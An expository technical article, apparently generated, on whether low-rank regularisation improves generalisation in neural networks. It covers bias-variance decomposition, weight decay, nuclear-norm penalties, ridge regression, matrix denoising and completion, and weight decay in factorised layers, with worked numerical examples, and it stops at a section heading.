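# Does low-rank regularisation improve generalisation?

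## The argument that smaller, simpler weights generalise better

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of the weights are arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. Regularisation is any change to training meant to reduce error on new examples, even if it increases error on the training examples. The most common form adds a penalty on the weights to the quantity that training minimises. Low-rank regularisation favours weight matrices that act along only a few independent directions, either through such a penalty or through the way the network stores its weights.

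Low-rank weight matrices are useful to engineers because they take less memory and fewer multiplications. Experiments have had mixed results on whether they also generalise better, meaning that they give better predictions outside the training set. The statistical argument that they do is that a penalty worsens the fit to the training data but makes the fitted model depend less on which examples the training set happened to contain, and that this gain outweighs the loss.

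### Training error, test error and the gap

A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The training error is the average loss over the training examples. The test error is the average loss over new examples from the same source, and it estimates the expected loss, which is the average over everything the source could produce. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) defines the generalisation gap as the expected loss minus the training error. A model overfits when some other model with a higher training error would do better on new data. It underfits when it misses real structure in the data, so that its training error is high as well as its test error.

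A small gap between training and test error does not by itself mean a low test error. A model that returns the same constant for every input has almost no gap, but it predicts badly on both sets.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) starts from the observation that a more complex model can always fit the training data better but may still do worse on new data. Choosing a model therefore requires a rule for when extra complexity is worthwhile, and the usual way to think about that rule is to split the error into parts.

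### Noise, bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought this split to the attention of neural-network researchers. Write D for the training set, f(x; D) for the prediction at input x of the model fitted to D, and g(x) for the average outcome at x. Write f̄(x) for the average prediction at x over all the training sets of the same size that the source might have produced. The expected squared error at x is then

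E[(y − g(x))²] + (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x; D) − f̄(x))²].

The noise term, E[(y − g(x))²], averages over the outcomes y that can occur at the same input, and no model can reduce it. The squared bias, (f̄(x) − g(x))², is the squared difference between the truth and the fitted model averaged over training sets. The variance, E[(f(x; D) − f̄(x))²], is the average squared distance between the model fitted to each training set and that average model. The formula follows from adding and subtracting g(x) and f̄(x) inside the square and expanding. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero.

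Geman and colleagues concluded that, in general, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Two extreme models illustrate this. A function chosen without looking at the data has no variance but usually a large bias. A curve drawn through every noisy data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise.

Measured bias and variance depend on which parts of the training data the experimenter redraws. In the usual version, each new training set has new inputs and new outcomes. In the fixed-design version, the inputs stay the same and only the noise in the outcomes changes. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the fixed-design version tends to give a larger bias and a smaller variance, so figures from the two versions are not comparable. The simple additive split into bias and variance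 also applies to squared error. Neal points out that the losses common in classification, including the cross-entropy loss that language models use, have no such split, though people still use the terms for them.

### One coefficient

The simplest case has one unknown number, θ. Suppose the data yield an estimate x of θ that is right on average and has variance v. Regularisation replaces x with the w that minimises (w − x)² + λw², where λ, the regularisation strength, sets how heavily the penalty w² counts. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = x/(1 + λ), so the penalty shrinks the estimate by a fixed proportion.

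The average of w is θ/(1 + λ), which misses θ by λθ/(1 + λ). Dividing x by 1 + λ divides its variance by (1 + λ)². The expected squared error of w is therefore

(λ²θ² + v)/(1 + λ)².

The error's derivative in λ has the same sign as λθ² − v, so the error falls until λ = v/θ² and rises after that. Whenever there is any noise, the slope at λ = 0 is negative, so a small amount of shrinkage helps. How much it helps, and how soon further shrinkage starts to raise the error, depend on the sizes of v and θ².

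Let θ = 2, and let each observation equal θ plus noise of variance 1. One observation gives v = 1, and the average of twenty gives v = 0.05. The table lists expected values. The error on a new observation is the error in estimating θ plus the noise variance of 1.

| Observations | λ | Squared bias | Variance | Error in estimating θ | Training error | Error on a new observation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
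| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.192 | 1.112 | 1.192 | 0.08 |

With one observation, λ = 0.25 is the best choice and cuts the error in θ from 1 to 0.8. Raising λ to 1 increases the error to 1.25, which is worse than with no penalty. With twenty observations, λ = 0.25 nearly quadruples the error, from 0.05 to 0.192. The squared bias is 0.16 in both cases because more data do not reduce it, while the variance that the penalty could remove is twenty times smaller. The best λ is now 0.0125, and it reduces the error by just over one per cent.

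The generalisation gap can be a misleading way to judge a penalty, as the last column of the table shows, because a penalty can narrow the gap simply by making the training error worse. With one observation, the gap falls from 2 to 1.6 to 1 as λ grows, but the error on new data falls and then rises.

### Weight decay

With many weights, this penalty becomes the sum of all squared weights. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, added half of λ times that sum to the training loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the penalty adds a term that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The method is called weight decay because, if the data had no effect on the weights, they would decay exponentially to zero.

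The penalty is equivalent to the shrinking step under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam and similar optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight individually and so would rescale the penalty's contribution too. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, describe the standard remedy, an optimiser named AdamW that applies the shrinkage separately from the rescaled gradient.

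Krogh and Hertz analysed a linear network that learns from noisy answers supplied by a "teacher" network with known weights. They found that weight decay removes any component of the weights about which the training examples carry no information and, at the right strength, suppresses part of the noise. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the mean squared weight of the teacher, which is the ratio v/θ² again. Their training loss is a sum over examples, so the same λ has less effect as examples are added. In the one-coefficient formula, adding examples reduces v instead. Values of λ from different papers can therefore be compared only if one knows how each paper scales its loss.

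They also tried weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English words. Their network had about 8,400 weights, and they trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on the test words. It also lowered the share of wrongly pronounced sounds, but by a smaller proportion. By present standards this is a tiny network trained on very little data, and the one-coefficient example suggests that weight decay should help in that situation.

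### Rank and the size of a matrix

A penalty can also use the structure of a weight matrix, which we have ignored so far by treating weights as numbers in a list. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the non-negative factors by which it scales vectors along those input directions. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

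*Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) sets out the standard measures. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which is 2 for a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 3 and 1. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, here √10 or about 3.16. It equals the length of the matrix read as a vector of four entries, so weight decay penalises the squared Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 4.

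A singular value of 0.001 adds as much to a matrix's rank as one of 1,000. Roy and Vetterli proposed a smoother measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They divide each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, compute the entropy −Σ p log p of these shares, and take its exponential. For W, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so the effective rank is about 1.75. Effective rank runs from 1, when only one singular value is non-zero, up to the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

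Suppose we want a matrix X that stays close to W while keeping a penalty small. We can find it by minimising half the squared distance between X and W plus λ times the penalty. When the penalty is half the squared Frobenius norm, Andriianov and colleagues give the solution as W/(1 + λ), which applies the one-coefficient rule to every singular value. When the penalty is the nuclear norm, each singular value σ becomes σ − λ, or zero if σ is smaller than λ. *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* (2008) proves that this operation, known as soft-thresholding, solves the nuclear-norm problem exactly. With λ = 1, the Frobenius penalty halves every singular value, while the nuclear norm subtracts 1 from each and sets any below 1 to zero.

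| | W | Squared Frobenius penalty | Nuclear-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Singular values | 3, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.16 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The squared penalty and the nuclear norm differ in how strongly they shrink singular values that are already small. The squared penalty shrinks each value in proportion to its size, so small values approach zero but never reach it. The nuclear norm applies the same shrinking force at every size, which removes directions that the data support only weakly by setting their singular values to exactly zero.

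Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying a matrix by a non-zero constant does not change its effective rank, so proportional shrinkage alone cannot lower it. In training, however, fitting the data also changes the weights, and it affects some directions more than others. Weight decay can then lower the effective rank indirectly by shrinking the directions that the data do not support.

A small nuclear norm does not guarantee a low rank either. Both shrunken matrices in the table have a nuclear norm of 2, and one of them has full rank. Researchers penalise the nuclear norm because penalising rank directly is impractical. Recht and colleagues note that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The nuclear norm is convex, so any local minimum found when minimising it subject to such equations is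 also a global minimum. It is also the closest convex approximation to rank on matrices whose largest singular value is at most one.

### Four premises

The argument from penalty to better predictions needs four premises:

1. The penalty restricts the model.
2. Restricting the model lowers its variance.
3. Variance makes up a large part of the error.
4. The restriction adds little bias, because the true function is simple in the sense that the penalty rewards.

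The penalty provably restricts the weights, and in simple linear settings this restriction provably lowers variance. How much of the error comes from variance, and whether the true function is simple, depend on the data. For some linear models and noisy matrices, statisticians have worked out exact conditions under which the penalty reduces error, which depend on the noise and the true function or matrix as well as the penalty.

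Adding a penalty to the training loss restricts the weights. Weights that exactly minimise the penalised loss have a penalty no larger, and a training loss no smaller, than weights that minimise the training loss alone. If the first set had a larger penalty, the second set would achieve a lower penalised loss, which is impossible because the first set minimises it. But generalisation depends on the function that the weights compute, and restricting the weights need not restrict that function. For example, many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's output to a standard size. Halving the weights just before such a layer leaves the function essentially unchanged, so a penalty on their size does not restrict the network's predictions.

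In the one-coefficient example, regularisation multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + λ)². Soft-thresholding a noisy matrix cannot increase variance either, because it never moves two matrices further apart. There is no such guarantee for large networks. Geman and colleagues expected variance to rise with the number of hidden units, the internal elements of a network. In their experiments on handwritten digits, variance dipped for the largest networks, which they attributed to incomplete training. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance again and found that both can fall as a network gains parameters. Neal concluded in a thesis that the decomposition is only a sum, so it does not prove that one part must rise when the other falls.

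These measurements are evidence against the idea that fewer weights mean less variance. They are weaker evidence against penalties, because the experiments varied the width of the network and not λ. Neal lists textbook examples, including polynomial fits, in which strengthening a squared penalty produces the classical trade-off. Theory gives some support to low rank in particular. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent and Alves (2025) proved upper limits on generalisation error that tighten as weight matrices approach low rank. These limits do not establish how large the variance of a given network is.

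Variance's share of the error changes with the amount of data, as the two halves of the first table show. Geman and colleagues made the same point about learning methods in general. To reach the truth eventually, a method must remove its bias slowly as the sample grows, so a penalty that suits a small sample should weaken on a larger one. In the one-coefficient example without a penalty, the gap between training and test error is exactly twice the variance of the estimate. The relation is looser in a network, but a large gap still suggests there is variance to remove, and a high training error with hardly any gap suggests a penalty will mostly add bias.

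The assumption that the truth is simple is the hardest to check. Hinton and van Camp justified weight decay by the principle that the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its weights and its remaining errors. If one encodes the weights as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, this total reduces to squared error plus a squared penalty on the weights. The penalty's strength is the variance assumed for the errors divided by the variance assumed for the weights, which is again the ratio of noise to signal. They called this scheme crude and advised choosing the ratio by trial on held-out data, which in effect uses the data to determine how simple the truth is. Krogh and Hertz conceded that, for non-linear networks, nobody can prove in general that the solution with the smallest weights is the best one, and they appealed to Ockham's razor.

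Small and low-rank are also different kinds of simplicity, and a penalty helps when it matches the kind the true matrix has. Suppose the true matrix has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), with singular values 3 and 0, and noise has turned it into W. The squared distance from W to the true matrix is 1. Soft-thresholding with λ = 0.5 reduces this to 0.5, even though it also shrinks the true singular value of 3. The best proportional shrinkage reduces it only to 0.9. But if W is itself the true matrix and is observed exactly, the same soft-thresholding raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5.

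## Ridge regression and noisy low-rank matrices

Linear regression extends the one-coefficient example to many coefficients, and bias and variance still have exact formulas. The model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of p measured features. The n training examples are the rows of a table X, and least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on them. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the quantity being minimised, so it is weight decay applied to a linear model.

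### When examples outnumber features

In *Ridge Regression*, Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proved that some positive λ always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares. They assumed that the outcomes follow a linear model and that the noise is uncorrelated across examples and has the same variance σ² in each. They also assumed that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many examples as features.

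One can rotate the features into directions that do not overlap in the training data. Let αᵢ be the true coefficient along direction i, and sᵢ the sum of the squared training inputs along it. The expected squared error is then

Σ (σ²sᵢ + λ²αᵢ²)/(sᵢ + λ)²,

where the σ² terms are the variance and the λ² terms are the squared bias. The derivative in λ is Σ 2sᵢ(λαᵢ² − σ²)/(sᵢ + λ)³. Every term in it is negative while λ is below σ² divided by the largest αᵢ², so the error falls at least until λ reaches that value. This is the noise-to-signal ratio v/θ² again, with the largest coefficient in the place of θ.

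The theorem does not specify how large the penalty may be or how much it helps. For example, with two directions, s = 10 and s = 0.1, and noise variance 1, least squares has an expected error of 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, nearly all of it from the direction in which the inputs barely vary. If both true coefficients are 1, then λ = 1 reduces the error to 1.0. If the coefficient along the weak direction is 10 instead, the same λ raises the error to about 83. The theorem then covers only penalties below 0.01, and λ = 0.01 lowers the error only from 10.1 to 9.2.

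An analyst knows neither σ² nor the true coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard pointed out that the best λ moves towards zero as the true coefficients grow, so anyone who uses ridge regression implicitly assumes some limit on their size. For this reason, they thought λ could not be chosen fully automatically. They recommended plotting the estimated coefficients against λ and picking a value at which the estimates had stabilised.

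The usual way to choose λ now is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest, for several values of λ. This finds the best value only approximately. Segert (2024) showed in *Flat Minima in Linear Estimation and an Extended Gauss Markov Theorem* that in two random models, ridge regression with the ideal λ beats every other rule that rescales the directions by a fixed function. But the error can rise steeply on either side of that λ. In simulations with cross-validation, a rule whose error had a slightly higher but flatter minimum beat ridge on most individual datasets.

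The 1970 theorem is about errors in coefficients rather than the prediction errors that matter for generalisation. The lecture notes *Kernel machines* give a matrix version of the theorem that covers both. Under the same rank condition, a small enough positive λ lowers the expected squared prediction error at every non-zero input.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

When features outnumber examples, the rank condition fails and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution. Statisticians long expected this solution to predict badly, because it reproduces all the noise in the training outcomes.

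Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, tested this expectation by predicting ten clinical measurements of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes in their liver tissue. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validated error had a clear minimum at a positive λ, and small penalties led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest λ tried. For four others, the error at tiny λ was close to the minimum.

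They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 64 examples and positively correlated features that all had the same effect on the outcome. With 50 features, the best λ was 31. Above about 600 features, the best λ was negative, and with 1,000 features it was −150. A negative penalty rewards larger coefficients, so it undoes some of the shrinkage already present.

That shrinkage comes from the many weak features. Minimum-norm predictions depend on the training inputs only through a table of inner products, which measure how much each pair of examples overlaps. Ridge regression adds λ to the diagonal of this table, where each example is paired with itself. If we add q random features to the data, each with mean zero and variance λ/q, then when q is large, each example's inner product with itself grows by about λ, while its inner product with any other example hardly changes. The table is therefore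 nearly the same as under ridge regression. Kobak and colleagues proved that, as q goes to infinity, the predictions of the minimum-norm fit with the added features approach those of ridge regression without them.

Suppose the best total penalty is 31, as in the simulation with 50 features, and we add a very large number of random features with a total variance of 50. These act as a ridge penalty of 50, so the best explicit penalty is about 31 − 50 = −19. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives a formula of this kind, in which the best explicit penalty is the best total penalty minus the penalty the features already supply.

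This result requires the inputs to vary much more in some directions than in others, and the outcome to depend mainly on the high-variance directions. The low-variance directions then absorb noise without contributing much to new predictions. Kobak and colleagues argue that real high-dimensional data often look like this. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best λ is positive for any number of features. Earlier theorems also gave a positive λ for any pattern of input variance, but they assumed that the true coefficients point in a random direction.

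Negative penalties are also fragile. In an experiment with 64 images of handwritten digits and 2,000 random features, the best λ was about −80, averaged over 80 of 100 training sets. The other 20 had a small singular value in their input table, and a penalty close to minus the square of that value makes the error extremely large.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out exact prediction errors for large problems and confirmed that the best penalty can be negative. They also gave an example of a two-layer neural network in which a zero or negative penalty helps. A model with no penalty (λ = 0) may therefore already be strongly regularised, in which case a penalty would mostly add bias.

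### Removing noise from a matrix

Ridge regression penalises coefficients without regard to rank. The simplest test of a low-rank penalty is matrix denoising, which means recovering a matrix from noisy observations of all its entries. In this setting, a nuclear-norm penalty soft-thresholds the singular values, as in the 2 × 2 example.

Suppose we know the true singular directions and only the four coefficients along them are uncertain. Noise can make a coefficient negative, so thresholding moves each one towards zero by λ and stops at zero. If the true coefficients are (4, 1, 0, 0) and the noise is (+0.3, −0.3, +0.5, −0.4), we observe (4.3, 0.7, 0.5, −0.4). A threshold of 0.3 turns this into (4, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1) and lowers the squared error from 0.59 to 0.41. A matrix with no zero coefficients, (2, 1.5, 1, 0.8), becomes (2.3, 1.2, 1.5, 0.4) under the same noise. Here the same threshold raises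 the error from 0.59 to 0.89. The table also includes hard thresholding, which sets small coefficients to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Method | Squared error, truth (4, 1, 0, 0) | Squared error, truth (2, 1.5, 1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Soft threshold 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Soft threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Soft threshold 1 | 1.49 | 3.07 |
| Hard threshold 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.07 |

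One draw of the noise illustrates the effect but does not prove it, and another draw would change the numbers. The explanation, however, is general. Noise always pushes a coefficient that is truly zero away from zero, so shrinking it removes noise. Symmetric noise is as likely to push a large coefficient towards zero as away from it, so subtracting λ leaves the scatter unchanged and adds λ² to the average squared error. Soft-thresholding therefore helps when many coefficients are truly zero and few are large.

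In a real denoising problem, the singular directions are unknown too. Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, analysed a large n × n matrix of low rank with independent noise of variance 1/n in each entry. The noise alone produces singular values from 0 to about 2. A true singular value x above 1 appears in the data as x + 1/x, but the noise completely hides any smaller one. The noise also rotates the singular directions, so the observed ones only partly match the true ones.

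The best correction accounts for both the inflated value and the rotated directions. It replaces an observed singular value y with √(y² − 4), or with zero if y is below 2. For a true singular value x, this equals x − 1/x, which is close to x when the signal is strong. Soft-thresholding has to subtract 2 from every singular value to remove the noise, even from strong signals that need almost no correction. The next table applies these formulas to three true singular values, with the squared error in brackets.

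| True value | Observed | Best shrinkage | Soft threshold 2 | Hard threshold 2.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.83 (1.56) | 0.17 (2.00) | 0 (2.25) |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 (1.75) | 0.5 (2.75) | 2.5 (2.75) |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.8 (1.96) | 3.2 (4.52) | 5.2 (2.12) |

For a matrix of rank r, the worst-case squared error is 2r with the best shrinkage, 3r with the best hard threshold and 6r with the best soft threshold. Soft thresholding does worst on very strong signals, but it can beat hard thresholding on weak ones, as Gavish and Donoho (2013) showed in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*. At a true singular value of √3, its error is about 2.38, compared with 3 for hard thresholding.

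All three methods are far better than leaving a noisy low-rank matrix unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a 100 × 100 matrix with two non-zero singular values, 2.5 and 1.7, to which noise adds a squared error of about 100. By the large-matrix formulas, soft-thresholding reduces this error to about 5.6 and the best shrinkage to about 3.5. Estimating every entry as zero would give 9.1. Most of the benefit comes from removing the 98 directions that contain only noise, and the nuclear norm does this well despite the bias it adds to the other two.

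### Filling in missing entries

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the observed ones, for instance predicting customers' missing film ratings from the ratings they have given. This is impossible without further assumptions, because a missing entry could be anything. But an n × n matrix of rank r has only r(2n − r) free parameters. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has 9,975, about one per cent of its number of entries.

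The standard method chooses the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that agree with the observed entries. Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, z), where z is missing. The nuclear norm of a 2 × 2 matrix is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of its squared entries and D is its determinant. Here that is √(3 + z² + 2|z − 1|), which is smallest at z = 1, where the matrix has rank 1. Minimising the Frobenius norm instead would give z = 0 and a matrix of rank 2, because each entry contributes to that norm independently of the others.

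The method fails if the observed entries are too few or miss the important part of the matrix. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, z) has rank 1 when z = 4, which gives a nuclear norm of 5. Setting z = 1 gives singular values of 3 and 1 and lowers the nuclear norm to 4, its minimum, so the method fills in 1 instead of 4. The missing entry is the largest in the rank-1 matrix, and the three observed entries do not constrain it enough.

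Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that such failures are rare when one observes enough entries at random. If the rank r is not too large, a constant times n^1.2 r log n entries suffice, with very high probability, to recover most n × n matrices of rank r exactly. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, reduced this to nr times a power of log n. They also showed that no method can succeed with fewer than about nr log n entries on random matrices of rank r, so nuclear-norm minimisation is close to optimal. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009) tightened the requirement to within a constant and one logarithmic factor of the optimum. It also noted that the matrix must not be mostly zero on the observed entries, since a matrix with a single non-zero entry, for example, has rank 1 but cannot be recovered without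 observing that entry.

These theorems assume exact observations. If the observations are noisy, fitting every observed entry exactly would also fit the noise. Adding the nuclear norm to the loss as a penalty helps avoid this, but it also shrinks the large singular values.

### Networks with quadratic activations

For one kind of neural network, training with weight decay is a matrix-recovery problem of this type. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) studied a network with d inputs and one layer of m hidden units. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output adds up these squares after subtracting their average. If W is the m × d matrix of weights, the output depends on W only through the d × d matrix S = WᵀW/√(md). Each training example therefore gives a noisy weighted sum of the entries of S, whereas each observation in matrix completion gives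 a single entry.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀW and equals √(md) times the trace of S. Since S has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is also the sum of its singular values, so the squared Frobenius penalty on W is exactly a nuclear-norm penalty on S. For example, if W has singular values 3 and 1, its squared Frobenius norm is 10, and WᵀW has singular values 9 and 1, which also sum to 10.

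When m is at least d, every local minimum of the training loss is global, so gradient descent that converges to a minimum has reached the lowest possible training loss. Erba and colleagues derived an exact formula for the test error of this solution as d, m and the number of examples n all grow large. They assumed random Gaussian inputs and outcomes from a teacher network of the same kind with m* hidden units. Gradient descent with d = 300 matched the formula closely. The penalty has a large effect on test error, but adding hidden units, and therefore weights, beyond m = d has none if one rescales λ to match.

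The trained network solves the denoising problem described above. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* that the learned S has the singular values one would get by adding random noise to the teacher's matrix and soft-thresholding the result. The strength of that noise and the threshold depend on λ, the number of examples and the noise in the outcomes.

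When the outcomes have no noise and there are enough examples, the best λ is vanishingly small. The data term is at its minimum at the teacher's matrix, so any fixed positive λ pulls the solution away from it. A vanishing λ still selects the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. For a teacher of very low rank, Erba and colleagues found that this solution recovers the teacher exactly once n reaches 3m*d. With d = 1,000 and m* = 10, that is 30,000 examples, although S has about 500,000 free entries. When a typical random teacher has at least d hidden units, the nuclear norm does not reduce the number of examples needed, because exact recovery takes about d²/2 examples, as many as there are free entries.

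When the outcomes have noise of variance Δ and the teacher has very low rank, the test error for large samples is close to 3Δm*d/(2n). This error is proportional to the noise variance and the teacher's rank, and inversely proportional to the number of examples. If λ is too small, the error also has a peak near the sample size at which the network can no longer fit all the noisy outcomes exactly.

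Real weight matrices rarely have singular values that are exactly zero, so Defilippis and colleagues made the teacher's i-th singular value proportional to i^−γ, with γ above 1/2. They obtained growth rates, but not the constants, by applying the equations beyond the range where the equations are proven and checking the results numerically. The table gives their rates for γ = 1 with noisy outcomes, where N = n/d.

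| Sample size | Error with a very small λ | Error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| N well below d^(4/9) | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| N between d^(4/9) and d | (N/d)^(2/5), rising with N | N^(−1/2) |
| N close to d | Peak, higher for smaller λ | N^(−1/2) |
| N between d and d² | d/N | N^(−1/2) |
| N well above d² | d/N | d/N |

In the three middle rows, the best λ is of order √(N/d), up to logarithmic factors, and a much smaller λ leads to harmful overfitting. In the first and last rows, any λ up to about that size gives the same rate. In every row, raising λ beyond that size increases the error. Far above √(N/d), the squared bias dominates, and with enough data, doubling λ quadruples the error. If λ is well above N/√d, more data does not reduce the error.

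The best λ in the middle rows grows as √n, where n is the number of examples. The training loss in this model is a sum over examples, so it grows in proportion to n, and the weight of the penalty relative to the loss falls as 1/√n.

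## Factorised image networks: weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty

In the network with quadratic activations, weight decay became a nuclear-norm penalty because the output depended on the product WᵀW and not on W alone. Something similar happens in a factorised layer, which stores its weight matrix as a product, W = ABᵀ. If A and B have r columns each, the rank of W is at most r. When r is small, the factors have far fewer entries than W. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, while its two factors with r = 32 have 32,768 in total. Some researchers choose a large r because the extra weights can make training easier, then multiply the factors together after training and keep only W.

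Training software normally applies weight decay to every matrix it stores. In a factorised layer, this adds (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss instead of an ordinary layer's (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.

### From squared factors to singular values

A single weight w can be written as a product ab in many ways, and the penalty depends on which pair is used. For w = 4, the pair a = 8 and b = 0.5 gives ½(a² + b²) = 32.125, while a = b = 2 gives 4. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, ½(a² + b²) is at least |ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. The weight decay penalty on a and b is therefore at least λ|w|, which is proportional to |w| rather than w².

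The same holds for matrices, with the nuclear norm ‖W‖\* in place of the absolute value:

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖ABᵀ‖\*.

To prove this, write W = USVᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix of singular values and the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors. Then S = UᵀABᵀV, and its trace is the nuclear norm. This trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of UᵀA and VᵀB, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖UᵀA‖‖VᵀB‖. Multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase a Frobenius norm, so the trace is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, which is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

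The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, in which case the factors are called balanced. Then WWᵀ = ABᵀBAᵀ = AAᵀAAᵀ = (AAᵀ)², so the singular values of W are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. Their sum is the trace of AAᵀ, which equals both ‖A‖² and ‖B‖². Every W of rank r or less has a balanced pair, A = U√S and B = V√S. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1, the balanced pair gives a penalty term of 4, which is the nuclear norm. Setting A = W and B to the identity matrix gives ½(10 + 2) = 6.

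### How training balances the factors

Srebro and Shraibman published the inequality in 2005. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed what it implies for training. Let L be any differentiable loss that depends on A and B only through W = ABᵀ, and let G be minus its gradient with respect to W. At a stationary point of the penalised loss, where all its gradients are zero, the chain rule gives

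λA = GB and λB = GᵀA.

Multiplying λA = GB on the left by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing λB = GᵀA and multiplying on the right by B gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. If λ is positive, it follows that AᵀA = BᵀB, so at every stationary point the factors are balanced and weight decay equals λ times the nuclear norm.

Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that a pair (A, B) is a local minimum of the loss with weight decay exactly when the pair is balanced and ABᵀ is a local minimum of L + λ‖W‖\* among the matrices that the factors can represent. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) applies this equivalence to LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by freezing its weights and training a low-rank factorised matrix to add to them. Limiting the rank to r does not raise the lowest achievable loss if the unrestricted nuclear-norm problem has a solution of rank r or less.

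Large networks rarely reach a stationary point, so it matters how soon the factors become balanced. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, A changes at the rate GB − λA and B at the rate GᵀA − λB. When one substitutes these rates into the derivative of AᵀA − BᵀB, every term that contains G cancels:

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB).

The imbalance therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the loss function and the data. If λ is zero, the imbalance never changes. In ordinary gradient descent, t is roughly the step size times the number of steps. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps, or 18 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128.

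The gap between the weight-decay term and the nuclear norm also shrinks exponentially, provided that the norms of A and B stay bounded. Kobayashi and colleagues need this assumption because their upper bound on the gap is the square root of the imbalance's nuclear norm multiplied by the average nuclear norm of the factors. Under gradient flow, the assumption holds for any loss with a lower bound, such as squared error, because the penalised loss never rises, so the penalty stays bounded. It can fail for a loss with no lower bound, such as −‖ABᵀ‖². The guarantee becomes approximate with noisy gradients and momentum, but the same team also observed the balancing in transformers.

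### A two-layer linear network

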